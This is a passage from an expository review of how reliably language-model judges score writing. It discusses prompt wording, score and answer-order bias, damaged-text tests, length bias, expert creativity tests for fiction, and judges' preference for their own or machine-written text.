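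The guidelines may be part of the problem. A story gets a 1 for surprise if its ending was obvious from the start or if it makes no sense. A person can probably work out what the researchers meant, but a small model may apply the wording unevenly. Beluga's repeated ratings for surprise did agree less with each other when it had the guidelines. Three of the four judges had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so a stronger model might make better use of long instructions.

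### Scores between the whole numbers

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that one number often dominates a language model's ratings, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The models also tend to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many texts therefore tie, and the scores don't reflect small differences in quality.

Their solution uses the probabilities that a language model calculates before it picks a word. At the point where the rating belongs, the model assigns a probability to each number on the scale. The score is the sum of each rating times its probability:

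score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a rating and p(sᵢ) is its probability, normalised so that the probabilities of all the ratings add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives a story a probability of 0.2 for a rating of 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. The score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. Another story with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the same ratings would score 3.7. If the judge gave only its most probable rating, both stories would get a 4.

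At the time, users could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for 20 answers at a temperature of 1. If four of the answers are 3, ten are 4 and six are 5, the average is again 4.1. Davinci's average scores probably fell at a temperature of 0 because the model then always picks the most probable rating. A story that usually gets a 4 but sometimes a 5 at higher temperatures averages more than 4, but at a temperature of 0 it gets exactly 4.

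Liu and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Weighting by probability raised davinci's average Spearman correlation with people from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's rose only from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues say this comparison is unfair because the unweighted scores contain many ties, which raise the Kendall correlation without making the judge better.

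### Do written evaluation steps help?

G-Eval also has the judge write its own instructions. The prompt describes the task, defines the quality, and ends with "Evaluation Steps:", which the model continues with a numbered list. GPT-4's steps for judging a summary's coherence are to read the article and identify its main points, compare the summary with them, and give a score from 1 to 5. This list then becomes part of the prompt for every summary.

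Without the steps, GPT-4's average correlation on SummEval fell from 0.514 to 0.500. Liu and colleagues present this as a benefit of the steps, but Chiang and Lee's follow-up, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), questions whether such a small difference is meaningful. Chiang and Lee also found that G-Eval's published fluency result came from a prompt without the steps, and that the released fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, while people had rated from 1 to 5.

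They ran their own test with ChatGPT on SummEval and on Topical-Chat, the set of 360 rated replies from 2020. For each text they averaged 20 answers. Two prompts asked for only a score, one with the written steps and one without. A third phrased the question as in Chiang and Lee's story experiment and left the form of the answer open. A fourth asked for a score followed by an explanation. The table gives Pearson correlations with the average human rating.

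| Texts and quality | Score only, with steps | Score only | Open answer | Score, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.450 | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.370 | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.403 | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.393 | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 |
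| Replies: coherence | 0.468 | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 |
| Replies: engagingness | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 |
| Replies: groundedness | 0.311 | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 |

The steps significantly improved three of the four correlations for summaries and significantly worsened the fourth. For replies, they made little difference, except that they worsened the results for groundedness (whether the reply uses the supplied facts). Chiang and Lee suggest that the results are mixed because the steps often just paraphrase the instructions. The steps can therefore help, but not reliably, and the two papers disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data itself.

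Chiang and Lee recommend always asking for an explanation. Doing so raised all eight correlations compared with asking for only a score. The explanation can't have improved the score directly, because ChatGPT writes from left to right and gave the score first. Chiang and Lee think that when the prompt calls for an explanation, the model is more likely to give scores that are easy to justify, and that these tend to be closer to people's scores.

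ChatGPT mostly answered the open question with a single number, just as it did when told to give only a number, yet seven of the eight correlations were higher. Compared with the open question, asking for an explanation raised four correlations and lowered the other four. Much of the gain from asking for an explanation may therefore come from comparing it with "score only", which was an unusually bad prompt. This would also fit Chhun and colleagues' finding that an explanation changed little, since their basic prompt did not rule one out.

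A poor prompt also seems to be more sensitive to changes in wording. When Chiang and Lee told ChatGPT to act as a human annotator, the correlation for the coherence of summaries fell from 0.450 to 0.308 with the score-only prompt and written steps. With a prompt that asked for an analysis before the score, it fell only from 0.635 to 0.589. In the story experiment, a similar persona barely changed davinci's average scores. The models and texts were different, but the contrast shows why a judge with stable averages may still be sensitive to wording.

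### The order of the scores and questions

Many prompts list a description of each score, usually from 1 to 5. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) rearranged these lists so that every score appeared equally often in every position. They tested six freely downloadable judges on several sets of texts, including HANNA's 96 human-written stories. With five scores, a judge unaffected by the order would pick the score in each position 20% of the time.

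On the stories, Gemma-3-27B picked the score that came last 29.3% of the time and the one that came first 13.9% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first score, picking it 26.4% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant preference.

When one prompt asked about all six of HANNA's qualities, a quality's average score also depended on its place in the list. The difference between the places with the highest and lowest scores, averaged over the six qualities, was 0.25 to 0.45 points, depending on the judge. The largest difference for any single quality was 0.77 points, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. That is more than three times the largest shift that Chiang and Lee got from davinci by changing the prompt or the temperature.

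Neither telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores nor changing the temperature helped much. Averaging over several orders worked better. Using three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, whereas averaging ten answers with the same order gave only 8% of that improvement.

These shifts also affect which text is rated highest. On three other datasets with four competing texts per prompt, averaging over ten orders of the score list, instead of using only the usual order, changed the top-rated text on 15% to 41% of prompts. Correlations with human judgments often changed much less, so a researcher who looked only at correlations could miss the problem.

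### Damaging the text

In the other kind of experiment, researchers keep the question the same and damage the text. Alongside their correlation study of dialogue judges, Zhang and colleagues automatically damaged replies from human conversations, for example by swapping a reply for a random one, replacing names or pronouns, repeating part of the reply or making it contradict the conversation. They also damaged whole conversations by shuffling the turns, or by having ChatGPT rewrite the chatbot's side so that it kept repeating itself. Each kind of damage was meant to lower one specific quality.

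They measured the result with a robustness ratio, the share of cases in which the judge's score falls by more than a set threshold:

R = (number of cases in which q − p > θ) ÷ (number of cases)

Here q is the score of the original text and p is the score of the damaged text. The threshold θ was 0.3 for random replies, 0.2 for other damage to single replies, and 0.1 or 0.2 for damage to conversations. The table gives the ratio for ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and Llama-2-Chat-13B, a downloadable model from Meta.

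| Damage | Quality that should fall | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | Relevance | 39.1% | 62.3% | 42.9% |
| Names replaced | Relevance | 16.0% | 39.1% | 33.7% |
| Reply contradicts the conversation | Relevance | 10.2% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Part of the reply repeated | Understandability | 13.9% | 12.7% | 1.6% |
| Words replaced with odd synonyms | Understandability | 45.1% | 30.7% | 6.5% |
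| Dull reply | Interestingness | 10.7% | 43.3% | 24.5% |
| Turns shuffled | Coherence | 53.5% | 44.0% | 15.5% |
| One turn replaced at random | Coherence | 73.0% | 49.0% | 7.5% |
| Speaker contradicts an earlier statement | Engagingness | 7.5% | 36.5% | 53.5% |
| Chatbot repeats part of each reply | Engagingness | 9.5% | 23.0% | 66.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell by enough to count as detecting the damage in only 39% of cases with a random reply, 10% with a contradiction and 14% with repetition. Yet on average its scores correlated better with the reference ratings than those of any of the other 29 models in the main comparison. At dialogue level, Llama-2-Chat-13B's scores correlated clearly less well with the reference ratings than ChatGPT's, but it detected more of the damage, 38.6% on average compared with 22.2%.

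ChatGPT and PaLM 2 gave ratings from 1 to 5, while the downloadable models' scores were probabilities between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they put these on the same scale before applying the threshold, and the exact percentages depend on it. If they didn't, ChatGPT's average rating for a random reply often fell by no more than 0.3 points out of 5, or not at all, which is a serious failure. If they did, a drop of a full point might not have counted, and ChatGPT was a better judge than the table suggests. Comparing kinds of damage for the same judge is therefore safer than comparing ChatGPT with Llama.

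### Why a good correlation can hide these failures

A judge's correlation with human scores depends on which faults are common in the test data. Suppose that people rate 100 replies from 1 to 5 and give each score to 20 replies. Three of the replies that they score 1 contradict the conversation. The judge gives those three a 4 and matches the human score on the other 97. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores is still 0.93, although it missed every contradiction.

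Faults also tend to occur together. A weak chatbot's replies may be irrelevant, dull and clumsy at once, so a judge can rank them correctly by noticing only the clumsiness. That doesn't work for the contradictions Zhang and colleagues introduced, because the damaged reply can be as fluent as the original and use mostly the same words. The judge can find the contradiction only by comparing the reply with the rest of the conversation.

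Correlation also doesn't measure how far a score drops. A judge that lowered its score by 0.1 for every damaged reply would rank each one below its original, but its robustness ratio would be zero. In this respect, the ratio is a harder test than correlation.

Some of ChatGPT's misses may not be mistakes. A reply that contradicts an earlier statement can still be relevant. Someone who says they love dogs and later says they can't stand them is still talking about dogs. Repeated words can be annoying but easy to understand. Some "random" replies came from earlier in the same conversation and could have fitted the topic. The results include no human ratings of the damaged texts, so it is unclear how close to 100% a careful person would get. The misses on dull replies are harder to excuse. These replies should be rated less interesting, but ChatGPT's score fell by enough in only 11% of cases.

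All of these judges date from 2023, so the ratios don't show how well today's models would do. The gap between the two kinds of test could remain, because even a stronger judge's correlation depends little on how well it detects faults that are rare in the test data.

### Swapping two answers

A judge can choose the better of two texts instead of rating one. Researchers can then test the judge without human ratings by showing it the same pair twice, in opposite orders. If both times it picks the text shown first, its choice depends on the order and not on the content.

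Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers to questions on writing, reasoning, coding and other subjects. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. The actual share differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

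Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, with an agreement of 0.992. Repeating the question doesn't reveal this kind of bias, just as it doesn't reveal bias from the order of the score list. Norman and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so the usual settings might give different results.

A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini had a bias of less than 5 points. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared pairs of SummEval summaries and found 908 pairs for which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of these and the first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such pairs and also mostly chose the second summary. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with a much weaker preference for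 the second summary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order of two answers matters most when they are close in quality. This makes comparisons of two good stories less reliable. A judge can easily pick a coherent story over a muddled one in either order, but two competent stories have fewer clear differences to base a choice on.

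The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This removes the bias but leaves few verdicts when the judge is weak. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found that the two verdicts were inconsistent in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen-3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B.

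### Longer answers

Early LLM judges had a reputation for favouring long answers, but recent studies find a much weaker effect. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked sets of five answers and placed the longer of any two answers higher 53.7% of the time. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's choice, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

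The second result is surprisingly low. Users chose the longer answer 65% of the time in the chatbot comparisons that Chang and colleagues used to test BLEU. If the experts who rated MT-Bench had even a weaker preference for longer answers, judges that usually agree with them should show it too. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising, since they used a single prompt and one way of measuring the effect.

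Neither study tested padding by making a text longer without adding content. Researchers need such a test because a judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to the extra useful information in them, and a judge with no overall preference for length may still overlook padding. Two of Zhang and colleagues' tests came close, because repeating part of a reply makes it longer but no more informative. When a chatbot repeated part of every reply, ChatGPT's engagingness score fell by more than the threshold in 9.5% of conversations.

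Even if a judge doesn't reward padding, training a model on its scores won't discourage repetition unless the judge penalizes it. This may partly explain the long, repetitive replies in Gandhi and colleagues' training experiment.

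## Judging writing as good as the judge's own

Most of the judges described so far got their good results on weak writing. GPT-2 wrote the machine stories in Chiang and Lee's experiment and was the best of the ten systems in HANNA. A judge can do well on such stories by noticing which ones stop making sense. Recent models rarely write incoherent stories, so a judge needs other skills to tell which of two stories is better.

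A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a story's quality is the sum of two unrelated parts, coherence (C) and everything else that readers value (D). People respond to both, but the judge notices only coherence. The Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and people's is then

r = σ_C ÷ √(σ_C² + σ_D²)

where σ_C and σ_D are the standard deviations of the two parts. Let σ_D be 1. In a collection that mixes muddled and coherent stories, σ_C might be 2, and the correlation is 0.89. Among competent stories, σ_C might be 0.2, and the same judge's correlation is 0.20. Real judges notice more than coherence, so this is an extreme case, but a high correlation on old stories can't rule it out.

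### Llama stories above human ones

In their 2024 study, Chhun and colleagues used Beluga and Mistral in place of human raters because the two judges had ranked HANNA's ten older systems much as people did. The judges rated stories by five newer models, which Chhun and colleagues call the Llama models. The table gives each judge's average over HANNA's six qualities.

| Writer | Beluga's rating | Mistral's rating |
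|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 4.08 | 3.92 |
| Platypus2-70B | 4.01 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.95 | 3.83 |
| Beluga-13B | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| People | 3.42 | 3.46 |
| GPT-2 | 2.63 | 2.64 |

They conclude that language models write short stories at least as well as people, but no human raters scored the new stories. The evidence that the judges can rank systems comes from writers no better than GPT-2, but the conclusion is about writers the judges rated more than a point higher. Two judges gave similar ratings, but this adds little support because both had learned from similar collections of model-written answers and may share tastes.

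The conclusion could still be right. Crowd workers in Xie and colleagues' study preferred GPT-3's stories to human ones on several dimensions. But whether it is right depends on the human stories chosen for comparison and on who reads them.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

A much higher standard than Reddit stories is fiction from *The New Yorker*, which Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, compared with stories by three models. They first asked eight experts, including professors of creative writing and a screenwriter, how they would measure a story's creativity. The researchers condensed the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests and grouped them under the four headings of an established psychological test of creative thinking:

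- fluency: pacing, the balance of scene and summary, literary devices, the ending, and coherence
- flexibility: convincing perspectives, a balance of inner life and action, and turns that are both surprising and appropriate
- originality: in theme, in form, and in avoiding clichés
- elaboration: a believable world, developed characters, and meaning beneath the surface

A story's result is the number of tests it passes.

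The researchers took 12 *New Yorker* stories by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, and summarized each plot in one sentence. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. The first drafts were too short, so the researchers had the models expand them to within 200 words of the original's length.

Ten other experts then applied the tests to the stories. Four taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents, and four were writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. They read the stories in groups of four, in random order and without the writers' names. Three experts read each group, and each was paid $80 per group. Together they gave 2,016 verdicts.

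The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's passed 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and ChatGPT's 8.7%. The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group 89% of the time.

The same three models also served as judges. Their prompts explained each test and asked them to list the relevant elements of the story before answering yes or no. Chakrabarty and colleagues used kappa to compare each answer with the majority of the three experts. Here are seven of the tests, with the results for GPT-4 and Claude:

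| Test | *New Yorker* stories that passed | GPT-4 stories that passed | Claude stories that passed | Experts' kappa with each other | GPT-4's kappa with experts | Claude's kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 91.7% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Scene and summary | 91.7% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Ending | 91.7% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
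| Perspective and voice | 72.2% | 16.7% | 19.4% | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Avoiding clichés | 91.7% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Originality in form | 63.9% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Meaning beneath the surface | 88.9% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average of all 14 | 84.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 0.41 | 0.035 | −0.006 |

ChatGPT's average kappa with the experts was 0.016. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that none of the models' assessments correlate positively with the experts'.

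The result for meaning beneath the surface is especially clear. The experts agreed well about it, and they nearly always passed the *New Yorker* stories and failed the machine ones. A judge that simply passed the magazine's stories and failed the models' would have had a high kappa, yet all three models scored at or near zero as judges. All the stories were grammatical, but the experts saw a very large difference between them that the models missed.

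However, a kappa near zero can mean either that a judge applies the wrong criteria or that it answers yes to almost everything, which keeps kappa close to zero whatever its criteria. A lenient judge could still give the better stories slightly more passes. Comparing the judges' total passes would be a fairer check, because the experts themselves agreed more on totals (a Pearson correlation of 0.69) than on single tests. With only 48 stories, chance can also easily produce kappas of 0.2 in either direction.

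The experts' 0.69 covers all 48 stories, so much of it probably reflects their shared view that the *New Yorker* stories were better. The experts attributed more than 80% of the ChatGPT and GPT-4 stories to an AI. They may have marked down stories they suspected a machine had written, although the reasons they gave were mostly literary, such as clichéd metaphors, missing subtext and endings that drag on after the climax. The models had to lengthen their drafts, which may have made their endings worse.

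### Which readers should a judge match?

Chakrabarty and colleagues used experts because creativity research has long treated experts' collective judgment as the best measure available. Trained readers also agreed far more than lay readers in the figures collected in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found extremely high agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Teenagers' writing probably varies a lot in quality, which makes it easier for both people and language models to agree.

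Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that the experts' tests reflect a taste for Western literary fiction. A story told from one point of view may fail the test of diverse perspectives, and a skilful retelling of a traditional tale may fail the test of originality in form. A developer of software for popular fiction might care more about ordinary readers' preferences than about the experts' standards.

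The gap between professional and machine writing may also have shrunk since 2023. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 writers with MFA training and 131 lay readers chose between human and machine excerpts with the same content. They were not told that an AI had written any of them. The study reports that models fine-tuned on high-quality books can write at expert level. If so, telling professional from machine writing would be harder now, even for a judge that could recognise *New Yorker* fiction in 2023.

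### Two hundred stories, old and new

The stories in Tutone and colleagues' study are much newer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from WritingPrompts premises. Tutone and colleagues compared them with 100 stories by Reddit users from the same collection. Neither the human raters nor the judge was told who had written a story. The judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, scored each dimension in a separate conversation and repeated the process three times.

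Each cell below gives the mean for human stories, the mean for machine stories and, in brackets, the machine stories' lead.

| Dimension | People's ratings | Judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 / 3.50 (0.23) | 4.42 / 4.97 (0.55) |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 / 3.48 (0.16) | 4.61 / 5.00 (0.39) |
| Elaboration | 3.17 / 3.54 (0.37) | 4.86 / 5.00 (0.14) |
| Fluency | 3.44 / 3.63 (0.19) | 4.43 / 5.00 (0.57) |
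| Flexibility | 3.04 / 3.23 (0.19) | 4.34 / 4.98 (0.64) |
| Novelty | 3.03 / 3.18 (0.15) | 4.20 / 4.90 (0.70) |
| Originality | 3.13 / 3.18 (0.05) | 4.68 / 5.00 (0.32) |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 3.07 (−0.13) | 4.77 / 4.90 (0.13) |
| Usefulness | 3.03 / 3.12 (0.09) | 3.53 / 4.07 (0.54) |
| Value | 2.90 / 3.08 (0.18) | 4.65 / 5.00 (0.35) |
| Creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 (0.11) | 4.90 / 5.00 (0.10) |

People's ratings of the two sets differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, and the machine stories scored higher on both. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions and gave them a perfect mean score on six. Tutone and colleagues call this a strong bias in favour of AI-generated text.

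The direction of the judge's preference is weak evidence for that, because people's average scores differed in the same direction on every dimension except surprise. The size of the gap is better evidence on some dimensions. For novelty, the judge's gap was 0.70, while people's true gap, given the standard errors, was between about −0.10 and 0.40. For creativity, the two gaps were almost identical, but the judge had given the human stories 4.90, which left it almost no room to score anything higher.

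The instructions may explain part of this generosity. In the judge's instructions, a 5 meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect", while on the human raters' scale it meant "excellent". Any competent story contains clear evidence of elaboration or fluency, even if it is excellent at neither. A stricter description of the scale might have spread the scores out, though it might not have brought the judge's ranking of the stories closer to the human raters' ranking.

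The judge's creativity ratings also seem to have measured something different from people's, which may help explain its weak correlations with people on the human-written stories (0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise). People's creativity ratings correlated most with their ratings for qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

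#### How far the result can be trusted

The 115 volunteers produced only 441 evaluations, an average of 2.21 per story. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which lowers any judge's correlation with them and can hide real differences between the two sets. The finding that people rated the sets alike on nine dimensions is therefore less certain than it sounds. Noise can't be the only reason for the near-zero correlation on surprise, though, because the same volunteers' ratings of elaboration correlated with the judge's at 0.31.

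The volunteers included 105 native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian or English. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, and each model translated its own. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore partly rating Gemini's prose, which may have narrowed the difference between the human and model stories.

The two sets also came from different premises, so the machine stories may have started from better or worse ideas. The judge's prompt included the story but not its premise. Usefulness depends partly on how well a story fits the request, so the judge's usefulness scores are weak evidence of how useful the stories were.

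None of these problems would readily make a judge give full marks to 100 stories by five different models, but a weakness of this particular judge might. Llama 3.3 was already old by 2026, and Tutone and colleagues chose it because other researchers can rerun it at a reasonable cost. They acknowledge that proprietary judges could behave differently.

A study with seven models as judges suggests that the problem isn't confined to Llama. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had models including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 200 short literary texts in Persian, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. Five people had also rated each text. On creativity, the models' average Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.339 for the human texts and 0.196 for the GPT-3.5 texts. On emotion, it was also lower for the GPT-3.5 texts (0.089, against 0.196),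 but on originality it was about 0.40 for both.

These texts are often a single sentence long, so they test how well a judge evaluates imagery more than how well it understands a story. All the machine texts came from one model, so they may have differed less from each other, which would lower the correlations even for a fair judge.

### Do judges favour their own text?

Tutone and colleagues describe their judge's behaviour as self-preference, which usually means a model's tendency to rate its own text above other text that people consider equally good. The judge, Llama 3.3, wrote none of the stories, so it can't have shown self-preference in this sense. The research on self-preference is still relevant, because some of the possible causes would also make a judge favour other models' text.

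The best-known experiment on why models favour their own writing used news summaries. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 articles that already had human summaries. They then showed a model its own summary next to one from another source and asked which was better and, separately, which it had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probabilities of the model choosing its own.

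All three models favoured their own summaries, and this was visible even without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, it would give its own summaries 0.3. In the experiment, the two models' probabilities for their own summaries added up to more than 1, so at least one was favouring itself or the two had different standards.

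GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same relationship.

Panickssery and colleagues suggest that models prefer their own writing because they recognise it, though they say the correlation doesn't prove this. Training also made the models more confident in their choices overall, which could push both the recognition and preference scores away from 0.5. The researchers ran a more direct test by labelling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary that carried their own name on one of the two sets of articles. The labels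 made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

Recognition may matter less for fiction. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues in which GPT-4 was given pairs of ten-sentence fables and picked out its own less than half the time.

#### Familiar text

Judges may also give higher scores to text they find predictable. A model's own output has low perplexity for that model, and other models' output may too, since many of them were trained on similar data. This could explain a preference for machine stories in general, even if the judge doesn't recognize their source.

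The evidence is mixed on whether judges favor their own outputs only because the text is familiar to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similarly low perplexity, meaning text the judge found about as predictable. On programming tasks, the ratio that measures self-preference was still 1.48, where 1 means none, so familiarity could not fully explain it. On health questions, the ratio was only 1.03. Self-preference was much stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the programming tasks.

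*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also gives evidence against familiarity as the explanation. Judges scored a text higher when it was labelled as their own than when the same text was labelled as another model's. Familiarity can't explain that difference, because the words were identical. However, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, found that hiding the writer's identity removed only about 8% of judges' bias towards their own answers. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

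A model might favour its own writing without recognising it. It tends to write what it has learned to treat as a good answer, and it may apply the same standard when judging.

Tutone and colleagues measured how predictable each story was to the judge itself and found that more predictable stories scored higher on all 11 dimensions. The relationship was strongest for originality and novelty, where one might expect predictable stories to score lower. This pattern may partly reflect the difference between the human and machine stories, since machine stories could be more predictable and also score higher for some other reason. People also gave somewhat higher ratings to the more predictable human-written stories, so some of the judge's apparent preference for familiar text may be one that readers share.

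#### How much of it is real

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's text may really be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model will often choose its own answers even if it is unbiased, so how often it does this is weak evidence of bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that isn't sure which answer is right will make mistakes, and some of them will favour its own answer by accident. The paper therefore compares a judge's preference for its own text with its preference in a matching case where the text isn't its own. In reruns of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. After accounting for it, half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some bias remained.

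One way to avoid this problem is to compare a model's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* does. The quality of the answer can't explain a difference between the rankings, because every judge sees the same answer. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did.

Chhun and colleagues' ratings can be read in the same way. Beluga's stories averaged 3.84 from both Beluga and Mistral, while Mistral's averaged 3.95 from Beluga and 3.92 from Mistral. Neither judge rated its own stories higher than the other judge did, yet both rated all five models' stories above the human writers'. A developer who avoids self-preference by choosing another company's judge may therefore still get one that favours machine prose over human prose.

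### Judges trained on readers' votes

The most encouraging results for stories come from judges trained on human choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same premise and treats the one with more upvotes as the better story. Its test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards, and its training set has 43,827 older pairs.

Raw upvotes are a poor measure of quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least ten upvotes, and the two upvote counts had to differ by at least 25%. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later. Winners were longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Without that step, a judge trained on the data mostly chose the longer story.

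They trained several kinds of judge. The most accurate gives each story a single number, called a reward, and converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If story A has a reward of 2 and story B a reward of 1, the probability that A wins is 0.73. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the real winner. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores.

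| Judge | Agreement with Reddit's choice |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained on the older pairs | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

Claude chose the winner in nearly three of every four pairs without any training on them, whereas guessing would give 50%. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. Many losers felt dry, but they didn't generally have grammatical errors or incoherent plots. This is strong evidence that judges can do more than spot incoherence.

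For comparison, Tutone and colleagues' judge reached a Kendall correlation of 0.23 for creativity, which corresponds to putting about 62% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. LitBench is easier in one respect, because it leaves out pairs with similar numbers of votes. But untrained judges ranged from 58% to 73% on the same LitBench pairs, which suggests that a stronger judge than Llama 3.3 might also have done better on Tutone and colleagues' human-written stories.

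Asking a trained judge to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. Fein and colleagues think the reasoning adds noise when judging literary quality. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Zou and Xu (2026) instead fine-tune a model on reasoning that experts wrote. They argue that a fixed list of criteria can miss qualities in good creative work that nobody thought to include.

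#### From human stories to machine stories

Every story in LitBench's test set is by a Reddit user, so Fein and colleagues also tried their best judge on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and the trained judge picked the best and worst for each premise. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then compared each pair. They chose the story the judge had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance as a judge.

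Claude's result fits the pattern in the other studies, where a judge that does well on human stories can lose most of its advantage on stories by recent models. However, the comparison wasn't quite fair to Claude, because it used the pairs on which the trained judge's preferences were strongest.

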